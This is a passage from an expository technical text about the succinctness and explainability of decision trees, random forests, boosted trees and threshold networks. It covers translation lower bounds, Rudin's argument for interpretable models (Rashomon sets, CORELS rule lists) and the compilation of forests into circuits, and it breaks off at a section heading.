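The full table for 21 features has 2,097,152 rows, only about three times the number of leaves in the smallest tree. An algorithm that reads the whole tree once therefore does nearly as much work as one that tries every input on the forest. A computer can still do either with 21 features, but with 41 features the forest has 123 nodes and the smallest tree has more than 538 billion leaves.

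Most of that tree is repetition, because it has a separate node for every sequence of answers, even though only the numbers of ones and zeros so far affect the remaining steps. An ordered decision diagram can use one node for each pair of counts. Each count runs from 0 to 10, because the diagram stops when either reaches 11, so it has 11 × 11 = 121 decision nodes and two leaves. Ordered diagrams are also small for other functions that depend only on the number of ones. IRIF's *TD 8*, an exercise sheet from a computer science institute in Paris, gives a bound of (n+1 choose 2) + 1 nodes for any such function, which is 232 for 21 features, and notes that the order of the features does not affect the size.

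The diagram loses very little tractability in exchange for its smaller size. Free diagrams, which include all ordered ones, have the same complexity as trees on each of the four explanation queries that Barceló and colleagues studied. The bottom-up pass that finds a minimum change visits 123 nodes here instead of 1.4 million. The tree is so large because its branches can't rejoin, so its size doesn't show that majority is hard to explain. Letting branches share nodes removes the size difference in this case and keeps most queries tractable.

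### Fewer trees, larger trees

Bassan and colleagues found that most queries become tractable when a forest has a fixed number of trees. This is because such a forest can be translated into a single tree of polynomial size. The translation attaches a copy of each tree to every leaf of the ones before it and labels the final leaves with the majority vote. It turns k trees with m leaves each into one tree with at most m^k leaves, so any algorithm for trees also works for the forest.

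However, a forest with few trees may need very large trees. Suppose three trees compute the majority of 21 features, and take an input with exactly 11 ones. At least two of the trees vote yes, and the input's paths through those two trees must together test all 11 ones, for the same reason as before. Each of the 352,716 ways to place the 11 ones therefore needs its own pair of yes leaves from two different trees. Three trees with L yes leaves in total contain at most L²/3 such pairs, so L is at least 1,029. The forest also needs at least 1,029 no leaves. The forest of 21 trees has 42 leaves, while three trees need more than 2,000 and a single tree needs 705,432.

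Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023), in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*, quote a general version of this bound from earlier work by Kumano and Akutsu. A forest of T trees needs at least on the order of

(2^n / √n)^(2/(T+1))

nodes to represent the majority of n features. For any fixed T this grows exponentially in n.

Removing only a few trees increases the forest's size much less. Akutsu and colleagues show that n − 2 trees are enough for the majority of n features (n odd) if each tree may have on the order of n² nodes. For example, with 21 features and 19 trees, every tree first tests x1 and x2, the two features that have no tree of their own. If they differ, they cancel out, and each tree votes according to its own feature. If both are 1, the output should be yes when at least nine of the other features are 1, but the forest needs ten votes, so the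 tree for the first feature that is 0 also votes yes. If both are 0, at least 11 of the other features must be 1, so each tree votes yes only if its own feature and some later feature are both 1, which removes exactly one vote.

Removing each further pair of trees raises the exponent of n by one. However, the method relies on the majority function being simple. For forests in general, Akutsu and colleagues keep the trees at polynomial size only by allowing the smaller forest a small error rate.

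### The map of eleven classes

In 2023 de Colnet and Marquis determined, for every pair among eleven classes, whether one translates into the other in polynomial time and whether a translation of polynomial size exists. Decision trees translate into random forests, random forests into boosted trees, and boosted trees into threshold networks. Translating in the opposite direction can require more than polynomial size at each step, even with unlimited time. The table also includes the logical formats and lists a function that rules out each reverse translation at polynomial size.

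| Class | Translates into | What rules out the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | CNF and DNF formulas | the function on n pairs of features, or its negation |
| CNF and DNF formulas | random forests | majority |
| Random forests | boosted trees | adding and subtracting long numbers |
| Boosted trees | threshold networks | parity |
| DNF formulas | DNNF circuits | parity |
| DNNF circuits | threshold networks | certain CNF formulas |

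Translations can be chained, so decision trees also translate into threshold networks. Boosted trees with weights on the trees and boosted trees with weights on the leaves translate into each other, and so do threshold networks and binarized networks. DNNF circuits and tree ensembles are incomparable, meaning neither class is at least as succinct as the other.

None of the negative results in the table depends on an unproved assumption such as P differing from NP. Whenever a polynomial-size translation exists from one of these eleven classes to another, a fast one does too, so we avoid the problem that a small equivalent might exist but be infeasible to find, as in the factoring example.

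### Forests against boosted trees

A random forest is a set of boosted trees in which every weight is 1. Conversely, a forest can represent a tree with whole-number weight w by including |w| copies of it, with yes and no swapped on their leaves if w is negative. If every weight has at most eight binary digits, each tree needs at most 255 copies. Forests and boosted trees are then equally succinct, because 255 is a constant that doesn't grow with the model. With 32 digits the factor is still constant but exceeds four billion, so de Colnet and Marquis call this translation impractical.

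The gap between the two classes therefore exists only if weights may have more digits as models grow. To prove it for that case, de Colnet and Marquis use a function from Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov, in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates*. It has two groups of features. The first group has 4n² features and encodes 2n whole numbers A_1, …, A_2n, each between −(2^n − 1) and 2^n − 1. The second group has 2n features, which give each number a sign s_j of +1 or −1. The output is yes when

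s_1·A_1 + s_2·A_2 + … + s_2n·A_2n

is negative.

Boosted trees can represent this function compactly. Each feature in the first group adds or subtracts a power of 2, depending on the sign of the number it belongs to. A tree that tests the feature and the sign determines whether the power of 2 is added or subtracted. The power of 2 is the tree's weight, which takes at most n binary digits. The ensemble consists of 4n² trees with three tests each, plus a tree with a single leaf.

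The proof that a forest needs many more nodes starts by converting the forest into a threshold network with two levels. Each leaf becomes a unit that checks whether the input follows the path to that leaf, and a top unit adds up the results with weights of +1 and −1. Goldmann and colleagues analyse such networks as a guessing game. One player knows the numbers and another knows the signs, and the first sends a short message that the second uses to guess the output. If a small network computed the function, the players could do better than chance. They would pick one of the lower units at random, and the first player would send what the numbers contribute to that unit's weighted sum. The second player would then work out whether the unit fires and base the guess on that. The message is short because the weights are small, which makes the contribution a small whole number. The guess would be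 right slightly more than half the time because the output is a vote of the lower units.

Goldmann and colleagues show that no message this short can give that large an advantage. The first player doesn't know which numbers to add and which to subtract, and a few digits carry too little information about 2n long numbers. Every forest for this function therefore has size at least on the order of 2^(n/2) / n^(5/2).

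The function has 4n² + 2n features, so this bound is exponential only in the square root of the number of features. With n = 40, there are 6,480 features and the formula gives about 100, less than the 6,401 trees in the boosted ensemble. With n = 100, there are 40,200 features and the formula gives about 11 billion, compared with 40,001 boosted trees. These figures omit a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. The proof shows how the sizes grow, but it gives no evidence that forests of everyday size are much larger than the boosted trees they could replace.

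### Moving weights from leaves to trees

Programs such as XGBoost attach a number to every leaf and add up the numbers that an input reaches. De Colnet and Marquis found a simple way to translate these models into ones with a single weight per tree, so separate leaf values don't make a model more flexible. For example, a tree whose leaves have the values 2, 3, 3 and 4 becomes three copies, one for each distinct value, plus a single-leaf tree. In the copy for 4, the leaf with value 4 votes +1 and every other leaf votes −1, and the copy has weight 2, half of the value. The copies for 2 and 3 work the same way, with weights 1 and 1.5. The single-leaf tree always votes +1 and has weight 4.5, half the sum of the three values.

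An input that reaches the leaf with value 4 now gets 2 − 1 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 4, as before, and the other leaves also keep their original values. All the single-leaf trees in a model can be merged into one by adding their weights. The model's size grows at most quadratically, since a tree needs no more copies than it has leaves. For a model of 500 trees with 64 different leaf values each, the result has 32,001 trees, which is large but small enough for an ordinary computer to store.

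### Boosted trees against networks

A threshold network can represent an ensemble of boosted trees by using one hidden unit for each leaf. Each hidden unit fires when the input passes every test on the path to its leaf. The output unit adds up the values of the leaves reached and compares the total with the threshold. The network is only polynomially larger than the ensemble.

Parity shows that the reverse fails. A network computes the parity of n features with n hidden units, where unit k fires if at least k features are 1. The output unit gives them alternating weights of +1 and −1. If three features are 1, the first three units fire and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If two are 1, the total is 1 − 1 = 0. So 21 units are enough for 20 features, while a single decision tree needs more than two million nodes.

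An ensemble does better than a single tree but still grows exponentially. Each leaf corresponds to a term, namely the "and" of the tests on its path, so a set of boosted trees amounts to a threshold unit applied to terms. De Colnet and Marquis cite a theorem that Goldmann published in 1997, which states that any such unit needs at least

(1/4)·(4/3)^(n/2)

terms to compute the parity of n features, once n is large enough. The formula gives about 441,000 terms for 100 features and 780 billion for 200, while the networks have 101 and 201 units. For 20 features it gives fewer than five, so it says nothing useful about small cases. The theorem places no restriction on the weights, so fixing their number of digits doesn't remove this gap as it does the one between forests and boosted trees.

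The ensemble cannot use one tree's output as an input to another. A deep forest can, because it arranges trees in layers and passes each layer's outputs to the next as extra features. This makes parity easy to represent. The first tree outputs x1, and each later tree uses seven nodes to test the previous output and one new feature. For 20 features, the whole chain has 136 nodes. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness of Deep Forest* (2024) shows how to turn any decision tree into a chain of small trees, one for each yes leaf of the original.

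### Networks with weights of +1 and −1

A threshold network with small weights is easy to convert into a binarized network, even though a binarized network's weights must all be +1 or −1 and each of its units must connect to every unit in the next layer. A unit whose output has weight 5 can become five identical units. A binarized network can't leave out an unwanted connection, but duplicating the unit and giving the two copies weights of +1 and −1 cancels it. The wanted connections then count twice, and doubling the threshold corrects for that. The input features can't be duplicated, so the first layer requires a more complicated construction and one additional layer.

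The hard part is removing large weights. De Colnet and Marquis split each weight into powers of 2, turn each threshold unit into an ordered decision diagram, and replace every node of the diagram with a few small-weight units. Because the diagram reads its inputs one after another, a single layer of the original network can become a very deep stack. De Colnet and Marquis leave improvements for future work.

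*Simulating Threshold Circuits by Majority Circuits*, first presented by Goldmann and Karpinski in 1993, already gave a translation that adds only one layer. Its network tests whether a sum with very large weights is positive. For each possible order of magnitude of the sum, it keeps only the leading digits of the weights at that scale and reduces these to remainders after division by a small prime. Rounding or an unlucky remainder can produce a wrong result, so the network repeats the calculation for many primes and many multiples of the weights and takes a vote. For every input, enough of these calculations are correct for the vote to give the right answer.

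This solves the problem of depth but not of size. Goldmann and Karpinski bound the size of the network that replaces a single unit by a constant times (log W)^12, where log W is at least the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, (log W)^12 is at least 10^24. The diagram in the other method has on the order of a million nodes for 100 inputs with 100-digit weights. Both translations take polynomial time, but the other method's network may be too deep to be useful, and a network of size 10^24 would be too large to store.

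### DNNF circuits against tree ensembles

Parity has an ordered diagram with about two nodes per feature. Ordered diagrams translate into DNNF circuits, so parity also has small DNNF circuits. Boosted trees for parity grow exponentially, so tree ensembles are not at least as succinct as DNNF circuits.

The converse fails because some CNF formulas have no DNNF circuit of polynomial size, yet every CNF formula translates into a random forest by the construction Audemard and colleagues used, with one small tree per clause. Some forests therefore have no DNNF circuit of polynomial size. Free and ordered decision diagrams translate into DNNF circuits, so these forests have no small diagrams either, even though sharing nodes is enough for the majority function.

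### What a translation carries over

Explanation and audit queries about a yes/no decision depend only on the function a model computes, so equivalent models have the same answers. De Colnet and Marquis derive two rules from this. If models in class B can be translated into class A in polynomial time, fast algorithms for A also work for B. Any query that is NP-hard for B is then also NP-hard for A, because a fast algorithm for A would give one for B.

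For example, suppose a bank has a set of boosted trees and a program that finds minimum changes for threshold networks. It can translate the trees into a network and run the program on that. De Colnet and Marquis note that most of the translations on their map take only linear time, so an algorithm that is fast enough in practice for one class is usually fast enough for a class that translates into it. A solver that works well on typical networks may therefore be worth using even though the query is NP-hard.

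Audemard and colleagues proved that nine queries are NP-hard for random forests. By the rule about hardness, the same queries are NP-hard for both kinds of boosted trees and for threshold and binarized networks, with no new proof needed for each. The rule also covers classes that are not on the map, such as deep forests. A CNF formula can be translated into a chain of trees with one tree per clause, where each tree outputs no if its clause fails or the previous tree output no. The chain computes the formula, so the layers that let deep forests represent parity compactly also make all nine queries NP-hard, even with a single small tree in each layer.

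These rules are easy to apply in the wrong direction, and the paper's notation makes this more likely. In the introduction, C ≤ C′ means that C translates into C′, but in the formal definition it means that C′ translates into C. The propositions follow the formal definition, while the conclusion uses the sign both ways. For example, the proposition "random forests ≤ decision trees" correctly means that trees translate into forests. A reader who uses the introduction's definition would conclude that forests translate into trees and that every fast algorithm for trees also works for forests, which is false unless P equals NP.

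The lack of a polynomial-size translation between two classes is weaker evidence about whether they can share algorithms than the existence of one. For example, parity rules out a polynomial-size translation from decision diagrams into decision trees, yet the bottom-up pass for trees works on free diagrams almost unchanged. De Colnet and Marquis therefore go too far in their introduction when they write that, without such a translation, there is no way to turn fast algorithms for one class into fast algorithms for the other. In their conclusion, they say only that borrowing an algorithm offers no guarantee of success in such cases, and that it seems better to look for one designed for the class at hand.

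The rules also don't automatically cover questions about a numerical score, because a translation that preserves every approval and refusal may change the score behind them. The distinction between score and decision can matter. For example, Marzouk and colleagues found that SHAP values are tractable for the summed score of a tree ensemble but not for its thresholded decision. Copying trees and splitting them by leaf value both preserve the score up to a fixed factor, so SHAP values for the score carry over. They may not carry over under translations that only have to reproduce the yes/no output.

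### Limited depth and numerical features

The map allows trees of any depth, but people who train forests often limit the depth, and boosted ensembles often consist of stumps, which are trees with a single test. De Colnet and Marquis leave these cases for later, but some answers follow from older results. With a limit on depth, the class can't represent some functions at all. For instance, an ensemble of stumps is equivalent to a linear unit, so it can't compute the parity of even two features.

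The gap between forests and boosted trees remains, because the boosted ensemble in the proof uses trees of depth two, and it remains even for stumps. Goldmann and Karpinski mention a 1961 result by Myhill and Kautz that some threshold units with n inputs need weights on the order of 2^n/n. Boosted stumps can represent such a unit with one stump per feature and a constant. A forest of stumps needs at least as many trees as the largest weight, so the gap here is exponential in the number of features, not just in its square root.

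The map covers only yes/no features, but the translations between the tree-based classes also work for numerical features because they only copy trees and relabel leaves. Networks used in practice have smoother units than threshold networks. Akutsu and colleagues report that Kumano and Akutsu studied how to embed forests and decision diagrams in networks with sigmoid and ReLU units.

Translating a network back into trees exactly can be impossible with numerical features. With yes/no features, an equivalent tree ensemble always exists, though it may be enormous. Suppose instead that x1 and x2 can take any value between 0 and 1, and a linear unit outputs yes when x1 + x2 is at least 1. The boundary between yes and no is a slanted line. Trees with tests such as "x1 is above 0.4" divide the square of possible inputs into rectangles. A vote among finitely many trees gives the same output throughout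 each rectangle of a finite grid, so it can only approximate the line with steps.

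## The case that accurate models can also be simple

Proofs that one class needs exponentially larger models than another depend on particular functions, such as majority, parity or a signed sum of long numbers. A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay doesn't need to compute any of these, and many different functions may predict repayment about equally well. If one of them has a small decision tree, the bank can use that tree, however large a tree equivalent to its random forest would be.

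Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the leading advocate of this position. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables of data with meaningful features, such as age, income or the number of prior arrests. She reports that on such data, deep networks, boosted trees and random forests are often no more accurate than decision lists or logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed data set differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

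### Breiman's objection

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, took the opposite view in his 2001 paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman tested one training program, not the whole class of decision trees. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses splits by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall, so it may miss a better tree of the same size. Breiman's other simple models were linear. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can fit that curve, but a linear model cannot, because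 it has to change its score by the same amount for every year of age.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, gave contrary evidence in a comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. He reported that all his models with 27 to 36 applicant characteristics performed equally well on test data. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on these data.

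### From many good models to a simple one

The 2001 paper also contains the idea that Rudin turns against it. Breiman observed that many different models often describe a data set about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. The Rashomon set of a class contains every model f in the class with

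error(f) ≤ error(best model in the class) + θ,

where θ is a small margin.

Suppose the best random forest misclassifies 20% of a bank's applicants, and the bank accepts a margin of 2 percentage points. A second forest that misclassifies 21% is then in the Rashomon set. If a small tree disagrees with this second forest on at most 1% of applicants, it misclassifies at most 22%, because each disagreement can add at most one error. The tree is therefore also within the margin. It may disagree with the best forest on many applicants, since it only has to be close to one good forest. A large and varied Rashomon set therefore makes it more likely that some small tree is accurate enough.

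To show how the size of the set matters, Semenova and colleagues consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from the rich class. If the rich class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, 526 simple models are enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. They call the fraction of good models the Rashomon ratio. In general, a random sample of m models includes a good one with probability at least 1 − ε if this ratio is at least

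1 − ε^(1/m).

Another set of examples in the paper gives ratios about 100,000 times smaller than this formula does, so the formula is the safer guide.

The simple classes used in practice aren't random samples, so a second theorem replaces randomness with two other assumptions. The first is that every good model in the rich class has a simple model within some distance δ. The second is that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. Any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple model, and balls that don't overlap contain different ones. So there are at least as many simple, accurate models as there are non-overlapping balls that fit in the set. The argument doesn't require yes/no features or a yes/no output.

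### Checking the assumptions

The size gaps between classes also affect the assumption that every good model has a simple one close to it. For numerical features, Semenova and colleagues quote a bound on how well a fixed grid of N boxes, with one output per box, can approximate a smooth function. With d features, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many boxes, or about a million times as many for 20 features.

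With yes/no features, the assumption can fail completely. A decision tree that tests at most 19 of 20 features on each path gives the right parity for exactly half of all inputs, no better than guessing, while a small threshold network is right on every input. If real labels followed a rule like this, a simple tree would be useless. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later paper by Rudin and colleagues, gives noiseless labels generated by a complicated function as an example of the opposite case.

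Analysts can't easily tell in advance whether a data set has a large Rashomon set. The set that matters depends on errors for future applicants, which nobody can measure. Analysts can estimate the corresponding set for the training data, but that takes a lot of computation. Semenova and colleagues suggest treating similar accuracy across several standard algorithms as a sign of a large set, which takes less computation to check.

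They tested this on 38 public data sets with five algorithms: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data and counted a tree as good if its error was within 5 percentage points of the best. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about 5 points of one another. Where it was small, they performed similarly on some data sets and differed widely on others.

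This check requires training several models, but the analyst can do it before the harder search for the best sparse one. It is less informative than it seems, because two of the five algorithms, logistic regression and CART, already produce fairly simple models. When all five agree, the analyst therefore has a simple model within 5 points without needing the theorem. That margin is also wide when developers compete over one or two points.

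The measured ratios also show how little the random-sample theorem explains. A "large" ratio in these experiments was about 10^−37 percent, or one tree in 10^39. A random sample would need more than 10^39 models to be likely to include a good one, and there are far fewer short rule lists than that. If short lists do predict well, they must be much more likely to be good than random models are.

### Why noise favours simple models

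*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why so many models might perform well on data about people. Whether someone commits another crime within two years depends on events that no record contains, such as whether they find a job, so two people with identical records can have different outcomes. The paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy.

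The effect is easy to calculate for random errors in the labels. Suppose one model is wrong for 5% of people and another for 15%, and then someone flips 20% of the labels at random. The first model now appears wrong for

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%

of people, and the second for 29%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6, so a fixed margin admits more models. The variance of the first model's errors has also almost quadrupled, from 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 to 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 0.18, which makes it harder to tell from a limited sample which model is better.

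The 2023 paper argues that higher variance leads analysts to simpler models. It makes a complicated model more likely to fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new data, so an analyst who tests for this will switch to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four data sets, cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held back from training, selected shallower CART trees and boosted ensembles with fewer trees.

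The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, meaning that a larger fraction of its models is good. The paper proves this for decision trees with yes/no features under two assumptions about the data. In experiments on 14 data sets, the ratio fell as the maximum tree depth rose from one to seven. With so many good models available, the analyst may find one that is even simpler. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, the paper proves directly that adding noise to the features raises the ratio.

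"Good" here means close to the best model of the same class, so a high fraction of good shallow trees doesn't show that shallow trees match a forest. That conclusion has to come from the cross-validation step. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than proofs do.

The argument also depends on the amount of data. In their bound on the difference between training error and true error, the term containing the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n records. A lender with ten million records can detect patterns that noise would hide from a lender with six thousand, and a complicated model may then be worth having.

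### Three rules for predicting reoffending

The best-known example comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict whether each of 6,907 people would face a new criminal charge within two years. In most of ten runs on different splits of the data, their program CORELS produced this decision list or a close variant:

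- if the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict yes;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

In the other runs it added a fourth rule, for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of people in the test sets, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Each test set had about 690 people, so the difference is three or four people per set, well within the variation between sets. Always predicting "no" would be right about 54% of the time.

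COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but matching its accuracy doesn't show that simple models can match complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin points out that it would be interpretable if the company published it instead of keeping it secret. Random forests are a better comparison, and Angelino and colleagues state that their rule lists match the accuracy of such methods.

The list also shows that worst-case hardness matters little for a small model. Audemard and colleagues proved that nine explanation and audit queries are intractable for decision lists in general. But this list is equivalent to a decision tree with five tests and six leaves, so anyone can answer those queries for it by hand. For example, "more than three prior offences" is a sufficient reason for the prediction given to a 30-year-old with five prior offences, and an additional prior offence never changes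 a prediction from yes to no.

Reading the list helps explain why its errors differ by race. Both COMPAS and the lists wrongly predict reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues included race as a possible feature, but none of the lists their program found used it. Since the lists use only age, sex and prior offences, their disparity must come from these features. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, and they have 4.4 prior crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

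CORELS requires yes/no features, so someone has to divide numerical ones into ranges first. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's single category for people under 25 with narrower ranges, and two of the three rules use those ranges.

### How programs find small models

A program that fits a sparse model minimizes a sum of two terms:

(fraction of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model).

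A rule list's size is its number of rules. With λ = 0.005, the value used for the lists above, a rule is worth including only if it prevents at least 31 errors among about 6,200 training cases.

CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, which gives about 25 billion ordered lists of five rules. It uses branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. The program builds lists one rule at a time, and later rules can't undo errors on people covered by earlier rules. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.35. A partial list with four rules that is already wrong for 34% of people has a total of at least 0.34 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.36, so the program discards every list that begins this way. When two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, it extends only the more accurate one. CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it is the best within about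 ten minutes.

Programs for optimal sparse trees minimize the same sum, measuring size by the number of leaves. The problem is computationally hard in the worst case, but Rudin says that current programs find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. One of them, TreeFARMS, lists every tree in the Rashomon set. She says that trees built by programs such as CART may have 200 conditions when five would be equally accurate.

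This approach moves the hard computation from explaining a model to fitting it. As in knowledge compilation, an organisation does the hard computation once and then gets answers with little further computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which evaluates 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, finds that methods designed to produce sparse models take significantly longer to train.

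Scoring systems are linear models with small whole-number weights that a doctor or judge can add up by hand. RiskSLIM, another program from Rudin's group, allows only weights from −10 to 10 and penalizes each nonzero weight. One of its models predicts arrest within three years of release from five terms, each worth 1 or −1 point. Depending on the total, the predicted risk ranges from 11.9% to 95.3%. Because the weights are small, even counting completions is fast for these models.

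Additive models can be larger and still readable, because each feature has its own curve. To fit a sparse additive model, one can replace a feature like age with many yes/no features, such as "over 25" and "over 26", and penalize each nonzero weight as before. The weights for age that remain nonzero add up to a curve with a few steps.

Explainable boosting machines produce similar curves from boosted trees. In the basic version, each tree uses only one feature, and the program cycles through the features many times, with each new tree correcting some of the remaining error. Because no tree combines features, the program can then merge thousands of trees into one curve per feature without changing the model's output. Many versions add a limited number of terms for pairs of features.

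Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. The lists of three or four rules and the five-term score easily meet this standard. Hoadley's scorecards, with around 30 characteristics, would need a sheet of paper.

### Recent benchmarks on tables

Boosted trees were long the leading models for tabular data, but they now compete with tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks that a developer trains once on many tables. A user then supplies labelled records as part of the input, and the network predicts new cases without further training.

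Estimates vary of how much accuracy tabular foundation models add. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares them with tuned boosted trees on four data sets and finds gains typically below one percentage point. On the Adult data set, which involves predicting whether a person's income is above a threshold, XGBoost was right for 87.45% of people, and the foundation model TabICL was 1.7 points behind. TabICL scored highest among the foundation models on two of the other data sets. *TabTune* (2025), which introduces a software library for foundation models, reports larger gains, typically 2 to 4 points. Average accuracies were about 85–88% for foundation models and 83–86% for boosted trees. The library's developers have an interest in a favourable result, and they concede that boosted trees may still be preferable for large,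 well-labelled problems.

For a lender with 100,000 applicants, a gain of two percentage points in accuracy means 2,000 fewer mistakes. But these figures compare one opaque class with another. Among transparent classes, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* finds that explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, perform best at predicting numbers. That ranking helps in choosing a transparent class, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using one instead of an opaque class.

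In direct comparisons, simple and opaque models perform within about a point of each other when predicting reoffending, credit risk and power failures. These problems are all noisy, and Rudin took part in every comparison except Hoadley's. The evidence supports trying a sparse or additive model first on similar data, but it doesn't establish that the gap stays small on tables with millions of records or with little noise.

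Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, try to make the foundation models themselves more transparent. They replace the last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the labels of training cases. On 55 data sets, the modified models perform as well as existing foundation models. A lender could see which past borrowers determined a refusal and how much each counted. However, a large network still computes the weights, so an audit query about the whole model is no easier to answer.

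### Images and text

Sparsity in the usual sense doesn't help with images, because a rule about a few pixels means little to people. Rudin describes a bird-recognition network that takes a similar approach to the modified foundation models. During training, it selects parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. It then classifies a new image by adding up weighted similarities between parts of the image and these prototypes. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. A person can check which prototypes contributed to a classification, but a deep network still computes the similarities. The result is therefore evidence that a readable last step need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that a small model can recognise birds.

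In her 2025 paper, Rudin accepts that extremely complex networks dominate in vision and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. That explanation suits images better than text, because a sentence can continue in many ways, which makes the next word a very noisy label. Large networks still predict it far better than small ones. The amount of data is a more likely explanation, since with enough text a network can learn subtle patterns despite the noise. No rule list or additive model comes close to these networks at writing or translating. Work on sparse transformers aims to make parts of a large network readable, not to replace it with a model that fits on a page.

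## The case for training an accurate model and translating it exactly

If a bank finds no small model accurate enough, it can train a random forest and translate it into an equivalent decision diagram. The diagram gives the same output as the forest on every input, so the bank loses no accuracy, and it can use the diagram instead of the forest to answer explanation and audit queries. Translating a trained classifier this way is a form of knowledge compilation. Darwiche has worked on compilers for several kinds of classifier, and he and Marquis designed a logical operator that helps extract explanations from the compiled classifiers.

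Whether this is worthwhile depends on the number of queries. Suppose the translation takes C seconds, and a query takes s seconds on the original model but only t seconds on the diagram. The translation saves time once the number of queries exceeds

C / (s − t).

If the translation takes an hour and cuts the time per query from two seconds to almost nothing, it saves time overall after 1,800 queries. The bank has to repeat the translation whenever it retrains the forest. For some forests, the translation time C is enormous because every equivalent diagram is exponentially larger than the forest. The case for translation therefore depends on how large C is for the forests that people train in practice.

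### Sorting the votes of a forest

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) translates a random forest in two stages. The first stage produces a circuit of and-gates and or-gates. For example, a forest for identifying the hollyhock can have three trees, which output x1, x2, and x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4. At least two of the trees vote yes exactly when the flower is a hollyhock.

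The circuit has to check whether a majority of the trees vote yes. Listing every possible majority works for three trees, but 100 trees contain about 10^29 groups of 51. Ji and Darwiche instead use a sorting network, which sorts a list by comparing fixed pairs of entries. Each comparator takes two values and outputs the larger and the smaller. For yes/no values, the larger is their "or" and the smaller is their "and", so a comparator needs only two gates. Sorting puts all the yes votes first, so with three trees, the second entry is a yes exactly when at least two trees, a majority, vote yes.

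The network needs a power of 2 as its number of inputs, so the program adds a fourth tree that always votes no. Five comparators then sort the votes:

1. Comparing the first two trees gives x1 ∨ x2 and x1 ∧ x2.
2. Comparing the other two gives x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 and "no".
3. Comparing the larger results of steps 1 and 2 gives (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4) as the smaller value.
4. Comparing the smaller results of steps 1 and 2 gives x1 ∧ x2 as the larger value.
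5. Comparing the values named in steps 3 and 4 gives the second entry of the sorted list as the larger value.

That entry is

(x1 ∧ x2) ∨ ((x1 ∨ x2) ∧ x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4),

which is equivalent to the hollyhock function.

The circuit stays small as the forest grows. For 100 trees, padded to 128, the network has 1,471 comparators and adds fewer than 3,000 gates. Ji and Darwiche also ran this stage on forests of 1,000 trees, where the largest result had 3.8 million nodes and took 324 seconds.

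The method also works for numerical features and for more than two classes. Ji and Darwiche divide each numerical feature at the thresholds in the trees and treat each interval as one value. With n trees, class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when the number of trees that vote for i plus the number that do not vote for j is at least n. The program therefore sorts 2n values, takes the nth entry, and repeats this for every other class.

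### From the circuit to a decision diagram

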